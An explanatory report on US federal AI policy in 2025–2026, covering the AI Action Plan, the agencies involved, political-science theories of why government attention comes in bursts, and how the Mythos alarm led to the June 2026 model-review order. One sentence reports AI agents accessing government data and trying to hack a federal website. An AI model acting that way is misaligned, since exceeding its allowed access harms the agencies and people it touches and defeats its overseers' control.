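# Why governments react late to sudden AI capability alarms, and why leaders' decisions diverge from agencies' work

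## Who makes AI policy, who carries it out and what counts as an alarm

In the United States, the president and a small White House staff set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and departments and agencies carry it out, often over years. In 2026 the president's decisions diverged from the agencies' work. President Donald Trump had revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025, at the start of his second term. That July, the White House published the AI Action Plan, a strategy document that recommends about one hundred federal actions and begins with a section on removing red tape. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two months later, on June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable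 models. Agencies were still carrying out the 2025 plan, which provides for testing in partnership with developers but not for review before release.

Observers disagreed on how sharp a turn this was. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a break with earlier policy. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) read the order as a way to put off deciding on rules, since it doesn't require companies to share anything. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports much of both readings. Its opening section still condemns "overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause bars using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing. But it also offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer's other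 trusted partners receive it, and the Action Plan has no such provision.

### What counts as an alarm

A capability alarm, or simply an alarm, is news or a private briefing that an AI system can do something dangerous or strategically important that officials did not yet expect. Whether something is an alarm therefore depends as much on what officials expected as on what the system can do. The Action Plan anticipated something like Mythos on paper some nine months before it appeared, warning that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks. But the warning did not specify a model or a month, and a senior official can approve such a passage without forming any expectation.

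Alarms come in three kinds, which give officials different evidence. One is a demonstrated capability, where a developer or tester shows that a model can do something before any harm has occurred. In the main case, Mythos, Anthropic had the model, and the government had to take the company's word or arrange its own tests.

An incident is an event in the world. In September 2026, for example, the trade publication Nextgov/FCW reported that AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Investigators have logs and a victim to examine, and people then argue about how typical the event was.

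US officials learn of a rival's advance from a product launch or an intelligence estimate. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and the testing center at NIST, the federal standards institute, published a notice about it.

Different kinds of alarm can push policy in opposite directions. A demonstrated capability or an incident is an argument for checks on American developers, while a rival's advance is more often an argument for letting them move faster. Even an incident at home does not settle which way policy goes. In the same month as the report on OpenAI's agents, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

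### The federal bodies

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and led the writing of the Action Plan. Dean Ball, the former OSTP adviser who drafted the plan, said in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the office has no formal power, controls no budget and cannot hold up policy at any important stage. He put its staff at 25 or 30, against perhaps 150 under President Biden. Its influence comes from "holding the pen", which lets it decide between conflicting edits to a draft, and from having someone present who understands the subject when a senior official needs an immediate answer.

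The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy, traditionally had more influence than OSTP over technology policy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganized the council in late May 2025, and much of its AI work passed to OSTP. Ball thought this made OSTP stronger inside the White House and perhaps a little weaker in its dealings with the departments.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, reviews major regulations before agencies issue them, and sends agencies binding memoranda, including those on how they may buy and use AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy but runs no operations of its own. The June 2026 order gives the cyber director a role in most of the joint tasks, usually as someone others are to consult.

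The Commerce Department can forbid the sale of advanced chips abroad through its export-control bureau, but the standards it writes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are voluntary. NIST also houses the center that tests AI models. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that this center, originally the AI Safety Institute, was rebranded in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. The Commerce Department also expects it to develop evaluation methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the center's head resigned in July 2026 after three months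 in the job. NIST's director has overseen the center directly since then.

The Treasury normally deals with taxes, sanctions and banks. Under the June 2026 order, it must also form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Department of Homeland Security works through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but can usually only advise hospitals, utilities and other private operators.

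The order gives its most consequential job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and electronic intelligence service. The NSA's director decides which models are covered frontier models, those capable enough to fall under the voluntary review. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, but the order never names CAISI and gives Commerce only a consulting role, through NIST's director. Outsiders cannot easily check how the arrangement works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released it.

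### Political appointees and career staff

The government has about 4,000 political appointees, who owe their posts to the president and leave when the president does or earlier. Its career staff, roughly two million civilians, keep their posts when administrations change. Appointees choose the direction of policy and sign the documents, while career staff write most of the guidance, run the tests and manage the contracts.

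The government also chooses political appointees and career staff differently. Ball recalled that the Presidential Personnel Office, which vets appointees, wanted to know whether a candidate could predict the president's position on a question the two had never discussed. A career engineer at NIST gets the job through a merit process that doesn't test for this, and may serve under several presidents.

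Ball, who calls the "deep state" real, described receiving memos with no context and two hours to approve them. He also kept the full draft of the plan from the agencies until the end, partly because he feared leaks and partly because a career official with thirty years' service might bury it in comments. This is one appointee's account after four months in office, and the people who sent the memos would probably describe the two-hour deadline differently. Delay can also start at the top. The interviewer asked Ball about press reports from May 2025 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was personally approving every contract above $100,000, while more than 200 contracts at the federal weather and oceans agency waited. Ball conceded that such chains of command are known to fail this way.

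### The instruments, ranked by legal force

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone it covers, companies included | Another statute, or a court |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute grants | Anyone it covers, companies included | A new rulemaking, usually with public comment and often a year or more of work; a court; Congress |
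| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | A new order, on any day |
| OMB memorandum | The director of OMB | Federal agencies | A new memorandum, with no public comment |
| Strategy document | White House offices | Nobody | A new document, or neglect |
| Informal request | Any official | Nobody | A phone call |

Regulations can bind companies, but executive orders don't bind them directly. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that executive orders bind only agencies, and only within the limits of presidential power. A president who wants a developer to hand over a model needs either a statute that already grants the power or the developer's consent. The June 2026 order relies on consent.

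A later order had the same limit. On September 29, 2026, Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and it leaves the legal definition of AI as Congress wrote it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

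Executive orders and OMB memoranda are quick to replace. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, and OMB replaced the Biden-era AI memoranda in under three months.

A legal requirement does not guarantee action, though. A 2018 statute required OMB to issue regulations on access to federal data, but seven years later OMB had not issued them, and the Action Plan calls on it to do so. Informal requests can also stop an order. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on May 21, 2026, in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a few last-minute calls stopped that version, even though it already disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed another version less than two weeks after the postponement, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his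 own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

### The AI Action Plan as a document

Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, and allowed 180 days to write it. According to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, the plan's named authors are Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and crypto; and Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser. Ball joined OSTP in mid-April and by the end of that month had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the final text. The government had also invited public comments and received about 10,000, of which about 755 came from organizations, by the IAPP's count. Nearly all the individual commenters were worried about copyright, which the plan doesn't address.

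The plan, available in full in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three "pillars". The first covers innovation, the second infrastructure such as data centers and power supply, and the third diplomacy and security abroad. They contain 15, eight and seven subsections, each with a paragraph of aims followed by bullet points under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Many bullets open with the words "Led by" and the name of an agency. Others assign the job to no one, including the bullet on changing federal procurement guidelines so that the government buys only models free of ideological bias. No bullet has a completion date. The verbs range from "explore" and "consider" to "mandate" and "require", though a document of this kind cannot mandate or require anything.

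Ball secured the agencies' agreement, which Washington calls clearance, piece by piece. Each agency received the bullets that concerned it, along with the paragraph above them and any neighboring bullets in the same subsection. Ball compared this to running 20 or even 40 separate negotiations in parallel. He also used AI to simulate objections the agencies might raise. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month ahead, while the agencies saw it at the last minute, and Ball asked them to clear only their own lines. The method was fast, and agency leaders knew what was coming, but it also meant that most departments never had to reconcile their own tasks with everyone else's.

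The plan is advisory and doesn't legally oblige any agency to act. Zweifel-Keegan made the same point in ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up*, noting that some of its actions had already moved forward through executive orders but many were still only ideas. Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls". He chose actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, so the plan brought no new money. On the day it was published, Trump made some of the recommendations binding by signing three executive orders, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government.

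The remaining actions depend on willing agencies and an attentive White House. By Ball's account, agencies were very willing at first and began citing the plan to support projects it does not directly call for. If an agency would not act, his last resort was to call the White House chief of staff, whose "event horizon" he put at about ten days, much less time than a high-security data center or a military proving ground takes. Ball also observed that the provisions agencies implement are the ones with deadlines. The June 2026 order sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days for nearly every task.

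Ball left OSTP on August 11, 2025 (MeriTalk), nineteen days after the plan came out. He told Lawfare that implementation takes an entirely separate set of skills, which he did not have. By January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) had put OSTP's coordination of the agencies on the agenda of a hearing with Kratsios.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

The dates of executive orders up to June 2026 come from the White House's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Deadlines are counted from the day each order was signed.

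| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden administration's executive order on AI |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces the Biden-era memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI |
| June 3, 2025 | Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI |
| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan; Trump signs three related orders |
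| August 11, 2025 | Dean Ball announces his departure from OSTP |
| November 24, 2025 | Trump signs an order launching the Genesis Mission, on AI for science |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws that obstruct national policy |
| January 14, 2026 | A House subcommittee questions Kratsios on the plan |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall becomes director of CAISI |
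| May 21, 2026 | The White House calls off the signing of a first version of the model-review order |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs the June 2026 order |
| June 5, 2026 | The White House announces a directive on AI in national security agencies |
| July 2, 2026 | Deadline for the order's 30-day tasks, including the Treasury clearinghouse |
| July 20, 2026 | Commerce confirms Fall's resignation |
| August 1, 2026 | Deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
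| August 2026 | The administration finalizes the voluntary framework |
| August 14, 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 |
| September 2026 | CBS News reports that the framework is still unpublished |
| September 2026 | Nextgov/FCW reports that OpenAI agents tried to hack a government website |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order; the White House unveils an accord with AI companies |
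| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| November 28, 2026 | Deadline for the science adviser's draft definition of "super intelligence" |
| December 2026 | CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring the added ability AI gives its users is open for comment, until February 22, 2027 |

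## Why government attention to AI comes in bursts

Computer scientists had warned for years that AI models would learn to break into computer systems, yet the Trump White House sought early access to new models only after Anthropic announced Mythos. Political scientists have studied this pattern of delay followed by haste since the 1970s, mostly in pollution, natural disasters, health scares and public spending. They broadly agree that governments neglect most problems most of the time, but disagree about what ends the neglect and whether the burst of attention that follows is an overdue correction or a mistake.

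### Explanations from political science

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on the environment, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, some experts worry about a problem but the public does not. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Interest falls after people learn what a solution would cost and who would pay. The problem then gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programs that governments set up during the enthusiasm usually survive. Downs also thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, as with poverty in the United States. This part of his account fits AI poorly because AI capability keeps growing while interest in it rises and falls, so a drop in interest does not mean that the problem has eased.

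In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with federal officials and the people around them to conclude that problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately. When the three line up, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates who already have a proposal attach it to whatever problem officials are worried about. A recognized problem alone does not open a window. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives the example of US immigration, where the debate is so partisan that no proposal is likely to win support from both parties.

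In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Its effect depends on who is ready to use it. After each earthquake, a community of engineers and geologists pressed for better preparation, but hurricanes had no comparable group. An AI incident fits Birkland's definition fairly well, but a demonstrated capability fits it badly because the developer learns of it first, officials may hear of it in a private briefing, and nobody has yet been hurt.

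In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) trace bursts of government attention to how officials handle information. Officials rarely lack information, since agencies, interest groups and think tanks all have reasons to supply it. But they fix on one or two signals and neglect the rest until something makes a neglected signal impossible to ignore, a habit Jones and Baumgartner call disproportionate information processing. A careful decision-maker would instead combine the many signals into a weighted index and adjust policy whenever the index moved. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, for example, but treated the matter as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

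Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, put more weight on how people influence one another. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, which is easier when everyone is talking about them. Those who know little adopt what others seem to believe, which is reasonable enough for each of them. Others say what their audience expects, to protect their reputations. Together these motives produce an availability cascade, in which a belief gains credibility simply because more people express it. Activists, companies and officials can try to start one on purpose. Their main cases, including the Love Canal waste site and the apple chemical Alar, are scares that Kuran and Sunstein believe led to harmful regulation. They also grant that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto a neglected problem.

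In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor defined overreaction as a policy whose social costs, real or perceived, outweigh its benefits. In later work, Maor called a long-lasting, self-reinforcing overreaction a "policy bubble" and argued that leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, for instance to show resolve. According to a summary by Cahn, the political scientist Murray Edelman had earlier described effective leaders as stirring up anxiety so that they can relieve it.

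These accounts overlap, and one episode can fit several of them. They make different predictions about the response, however.

| Explanation | What the response should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Ambitious at first, then fading as costs become clear, with new bodies left behind | Interest that stays high after people learn the costs |
| Kingdon | An old proposal with a new justification | A response with no earlier draft or advocate behind it |
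| Birkland | Strongest after a public event that an organized group can use | A large response to something only insiders knew about |
| Jones and Baumgartner | Larger than the latest news justifies, because it also makes up for earlier neglect | A steady run of moderate adjustments |
| Kuran and Sunstein | Sized to the publicity, whatever the danger | A response that follows expert estimates while publicity moves the other way |
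| Maor | Costlier than its benefits, sometimes by design | Benefits that cover the costs |

The hardest of these to tell apart are a cascade and neglect followed by catching up, because both produce a large response to a small piece of news. If officials have ignored a growing problem for three years, a response that looks excessive beside last week's news may be about right for the three years. A cascade can produce an equally large response when the underlying danger has hardly changed. To distinguish the two, an analyst has to compare the response with everything that has changed since officials last adjusted the policy, not just with the event that set it off.

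### A simple threshold model

Suppose, as a simplified example of this catching up, that pressure to act on a problem grows by one unit a month. The government does nothing until the total reaches six units, then responds to the whole backlog at once and starts again from zero. Its response over six months is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6. That averages one unit a month, the same rate at which pressure grows, so the government does the right amount over the full cycle. But its response is one unit too small in each of the first five months and five units too large in the sixth.

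Kurtosis measures how much rare, extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from their average, divided by the square of the variance. Here the variance is (5 × 1 + 25) / 6 = 5, the average fourth power is (5 × 1 + 625) / 6 = 105, and the kurtosis is 105 / 25 = 4.2. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Raising the threshold to twelve increases the kurtosis to about 10, and lowering it to three reduces the kurtosis to 1.5. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has quantified the pressure on AI policy.

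*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares the mechanism behind these bursts to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of rock in place while stress builds, and the size of the eventual slip depends more on the stored stress than on the last push. In government, the friction comes from the bargaining and procedure that any decision requires. Researchers in the field call the resulting pattern of long stability broken by short bursts of change "punctuated equilibrium".

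Jones and Baumgartner simulated a less rigid model than the six-month example. Each period brings a random signal, which can be negative, so pressure sometimes fades without any action. The system can respond partially to pressure below the threshold, and the rest carries over to the next period. They ran the model for a million periods. Without friction, the responses followed the same bell curve as the signals, with a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis rose steeply as the threshold increased.

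Even without friction from procedural obstacles, a government would still act in bursts if its officials watched mainly one indicator. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner added together five indicators, none of them normally distributed. With equal weights, the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to that of a normal distribution. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

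### What the budget studies measured

Budgets are the best place to look for this pattern, because governments record them in the same categories for decades. Jones and Baumgartner examined inflation-adjusted annual changes in US federal spending authority, by program category, from 1947 to 2003. Most changes were very small, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were scarcer than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would produce. Baumgartner and colleagues then compared 32 data series on government and political activity from the United States, Denmark and Belgium, and found that none followed a normal distribution. The table gives some of their US results, using L-kurtosis, a measure related to kurtosis that is less affected by single extreme values. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123.

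| US series | Changes counted | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential elections, by county | 1,778 | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders, by topic | 607 | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| Statutes, by topic | 1,007 | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| New York Times stories, by topic | 1,072 | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Total federal outlays | 187 | 56.04 | 0.54 |
| Budget authority, 62 categories | 3,106 | 66.47 | 0.48 |

Budgets stand out on both measures. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to friction, since a budget needs agreement from many people at the end of a long process, while a US executive order needs one signature. Belgian executive orders need the agreement of the whole cabinet, and their kurtosis is 27.61, more than twice the American figure. The ranking of executive orders, statutes and presidential elections is less certain, because all three have the same L-kurtosis and the gaps between them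 in ordinary kurtosis may come from a handful of extreme years.

If friction works this way, a president and the agencies are likely to act at different speeds even when they agree. The president can issue an order almost as soon as an alarm registers, but the money and staff to carry it out must go through the most punctuated process in the table. Spending may barely change for a long time and then jump, perhaps after the president's attention has moved elsewhere.

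Friction cannot be the whole explanation, though. Editors can easily change what tomorrow's newspaper covers, yet the New York Times series is more punctuated than the series for statutes. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as a sign that imitation and fashion also matter, much as Kuran and Sunstein would expect. Jones and Baumgartner had found that their friction model alone produced fewer extreme changes than occur in real budgets, and suspected that cascades and the limits of officials' attention accounted for the rest.

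Sudden events in the world seem to explain only some of the bursts in government attention. Wars cause some of the largest budget changes, but a study of French spending since 1820, cited by Baumgartner and colleagues, found nearly the same pattern even excluding periods of war and occupation. Changes of government also explain less than one might think. Of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments set out in the Queen's Speech, only six came in a new government's first year.

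Some of the stronger statistical claims have not held up as well. Several of the same researchers argued that budget changes follow a power law, in which the frequency of changes falls as a fixed power of their size, and called this a general empirical law. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, tested the claim on 204 annual changes in US federal spending. The tests could not rule out a power law, but it did not fit significantly better than three other distributions. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a further debate over whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory describes. Even a confirmed power law would be poor evidence for any particular mechanism, because many mechanisms produce power laws, as Cosma Shalizi explains in his notes, *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*. The budget studies do establish that government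 changes course in bursts, but not how much of this comes from procedure, limited attention or imitation.

### What may make AI more prone to bursts

All of these theories predate the current AI industry, and one of their assumptions fits it badly. Jones and Baumgartner assume that information in politics is abundant because if one person withholds it, a competitor will supply it. This holds for warnings about AI but not for evidence about a particular unreleased model, because the developer has the model and can decide who tests it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a small number of private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Officials therefore have many claims about AI in general but can check little about the specific model they are concerned with.

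Bursts in AI policy don't prove that governments respond disproportionately, because developers also release their models in steps. Suppose a company's system improves by one unit every month, but the company shows it to outsiders only twice a year. The government then sees monthly progress of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, the same series as in the threshold example. A government with no friction that responded in full to every signal as it arrived would produce the same bursts and the same kurtosis of 4.2.

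Baumgartner and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own method. They assume that changes in society as a whole follow a bell curve, because thousands of unrelated problems get better or worse at the same time and the changes largely cancel out. They warn that this assumption does not hold for a single policy area, where a few shocks can dominate, and that warning applies to AI.

Developers also influence government attention by choosing when to announce a capability. They have reason to stress a danger, since a frightening capability is also an impressive one, and reason to play it down, since alarmed officials may impose restrictions. Officials who know this can reasonably discount what a company tells them and wait for something they can verify. In the threshold model, their distrust raises the threshold, so small warnings have no effect and a backlog builds up before one finally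 prompts a response.

Few officials can judge a technical claim for themselves. Kuran and Sunstein argue that people with good information of their own can resist a cascade, while people without it take their cue from others. OSTP has a small staff covering all of science and technology, so it can spare few well-informed people for AI. An adviser who cannot test a model can still see whether banks, allied governments and other agencies are worried about it, but each of them may be watching the rest. This suggests that giving officials their own testers and regular access to models would make their surprises smaller and more frequent. It would take evidence from several countries to establish whether governments with strong testing bodies do respond more smoothly.

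The threshold also changes with events. Baumgartner and colleagues note that an issue gets onto the agenda more easily when officials are already busy with a related one, and less easily during a war or an economic crisis. A model that finds software flaws concerns officials who already have budgets, legal powers and established terms for dealing with cyberattacks. A danger that no office is responsible for, such as a gradual loss of human control over automated decisions, might have to grow much larger before a senior official took it up.

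### Whether governments really prepare so little

The cases that seem to show governments caught unprepared may be a biased sample. If officials had foreseen a capability, built tests for it and agreed on a response, its arrival would not count as an alarm, however dangerous it was. A collection of alarms will therefore contain few cases of good preparation. Good preparation is also harder to see, because security agencies do much of their planning in secret and reporters have little to write about when a plan works.

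Chesterman holds a strong version of the crisis view, that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. But these examples work backward from the institutions to a crisis, and most decades contain a crisis. A fair test would also count crises that led to no reform and reforms that happened without a crisis.

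Chesterman's own example of swift action is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to it 28 months after British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. But governments had already adopted a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, after several years of negotiation. The protocol looks like a fast reaction if the account starts with the ozone hole, but the alarm helped to finish work that was already under way. The European Union's AI Act has a similar history. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a mass product, and legislators then hurried to add rules for generative models.

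Even in the United States, alarms explain only part of what presidents do about AI. Trump's three AI orders of July 2025 came out with the Action Plan, on a timetable set six months earlier. His December 2025 order against state AI laws responded to state legislatures, not to a new model.

A complete monthly count of federal AI actions would help, but it could not replicate the budget studies. The kurtosis of 24 monthly figures cannot exceed about 22, which occurs when 23 are identical and one differs. The period from January 2025 to December 2026 is too short to compare with half a century of budgets, so the case for or against preparation has to be based on documents.

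The best evidence that a government had prepared for an alarm would be a document, written beforehand, that describes a kind of event and sets out who does what in response. Draft orders, legal opinions and budget requests from before the alarm would also count, as would signed agreements with developers, finished tests and staff with the right security clearances. A general warning is not enough, because almost any later event would fit it. Speed is not enough either, since officials can improvise an order in a week or spend months getting a prepared one signed. Deadlines are more informative, because if an order gives agencies 60 days to produce a test, the test was not ready when the president signed the order.

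By these standards, the United States was partly prepared for Mythos. The Action Plan already provided for government testing, but it did not specify a capability that would trigger a review before release. The classified tests were also not ready, so the June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to produce them.

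## How an alarm becomes a presidential decision

Trump signed the June 2026 order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026. In between, senior officials met company executives, argued over who should lead, agreed on a text and dropped it hours before the signing ceremony. The order Trump eventually signed was nearly identical to that text. The documents and most of the dates are well established. Accounts of who persuaded whom are less reliable because they come largely from unnamed officials and executives, many of whom had taken a side.

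### What Anthropic announced and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. The company gave three examples that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

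Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It withheld details of many unfixed flaws, publishing only cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let the company prove later what it had known. Outsiders could check only a few of the thousands of flaws, all of them already fixed. The announcement mentioned continuing discussions with US officials, but no government agency was among the launch partners.

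### How the alarm reached the White House

Some senior officials asked about the danger before the public had heard of Mythos. About a week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part, as did the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call that included Elon Musk and followed a White House briefing on Mythos. That call took place the same week as a press report that unauthorized users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor, so it was probably separate from the one Reuters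 reported.

On April 7, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chief executives to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that many of them were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office for economic policy, later confirmed the Treasury meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

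The Treasury does not usually lead AI policy, but the White House had no "AI czar" after David Sacks, who had championed deregulation, left the post in March. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told associates that they planned to take a more active role, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Wiles had not usually dealt with AI day to day, but she was receptive to Bessent's concern for the financial system. She also helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

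The administration needed to reopen communication with Anthropic because it was fighting the company in court. In February the Pentagon had moved to cut Anthropic off, and it labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos anyway, Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On April 17, Wiles and Bessent met Amodei at the White House. A Trump adviser told Axios, in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), that the matter had gone up to Wiles because "everyone's complaining". When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Trump may have been deflecting, but in the public record, the chief of staff and the treasury secretary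 were handling the alarm well before he was.

Agencies had very uneven access to Mythos. By April 21 the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while the cybersecurity agency CISA had been briefed on it but had no access. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and that its acting director had told lawmakers its resources were "more limited than I would like". The Treasury and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were negotiating for wider access.

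### From briefings to a draft

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Others considered a formal review, which a working group of executives and officials would design. Hassett floated a licensing system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it.

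Part of the response predated the alarm. Cairncross's office had been discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports, citing one source, that this work began before the release of Mythos. This only partly supports Kingdon's theory, in which an old proposal gains a new justification, because the framework dealt with AI that governments use, while the order deals with models before their developers release them.

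Officials also disagreed about how fast to move and who was responsible for what. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had complained privately that AI policy was moving too slowly, and that Cairncross in particular was too slow.

On Tuesday, May 19, officials shared a summary of the draft with industry. Companies had been asking for the government's early look at new models to last 14 days instead of 90, and at least some wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the review. The summary kept the 90 days but gave the NSA the final say on which models the review covers. OpenAI supported the general design. Opponents of the order later emphasized industry's worries, but the companies had more chances to comment on the order than most of the agencies' future partners did.

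### The signing that the White House called off

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Sacks had taken part in a review of the AI order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to raise concerns. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff, and a White House official said the call "derailed it".

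According to these sources, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews before release would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reported that Musk denied killing the order.

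The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

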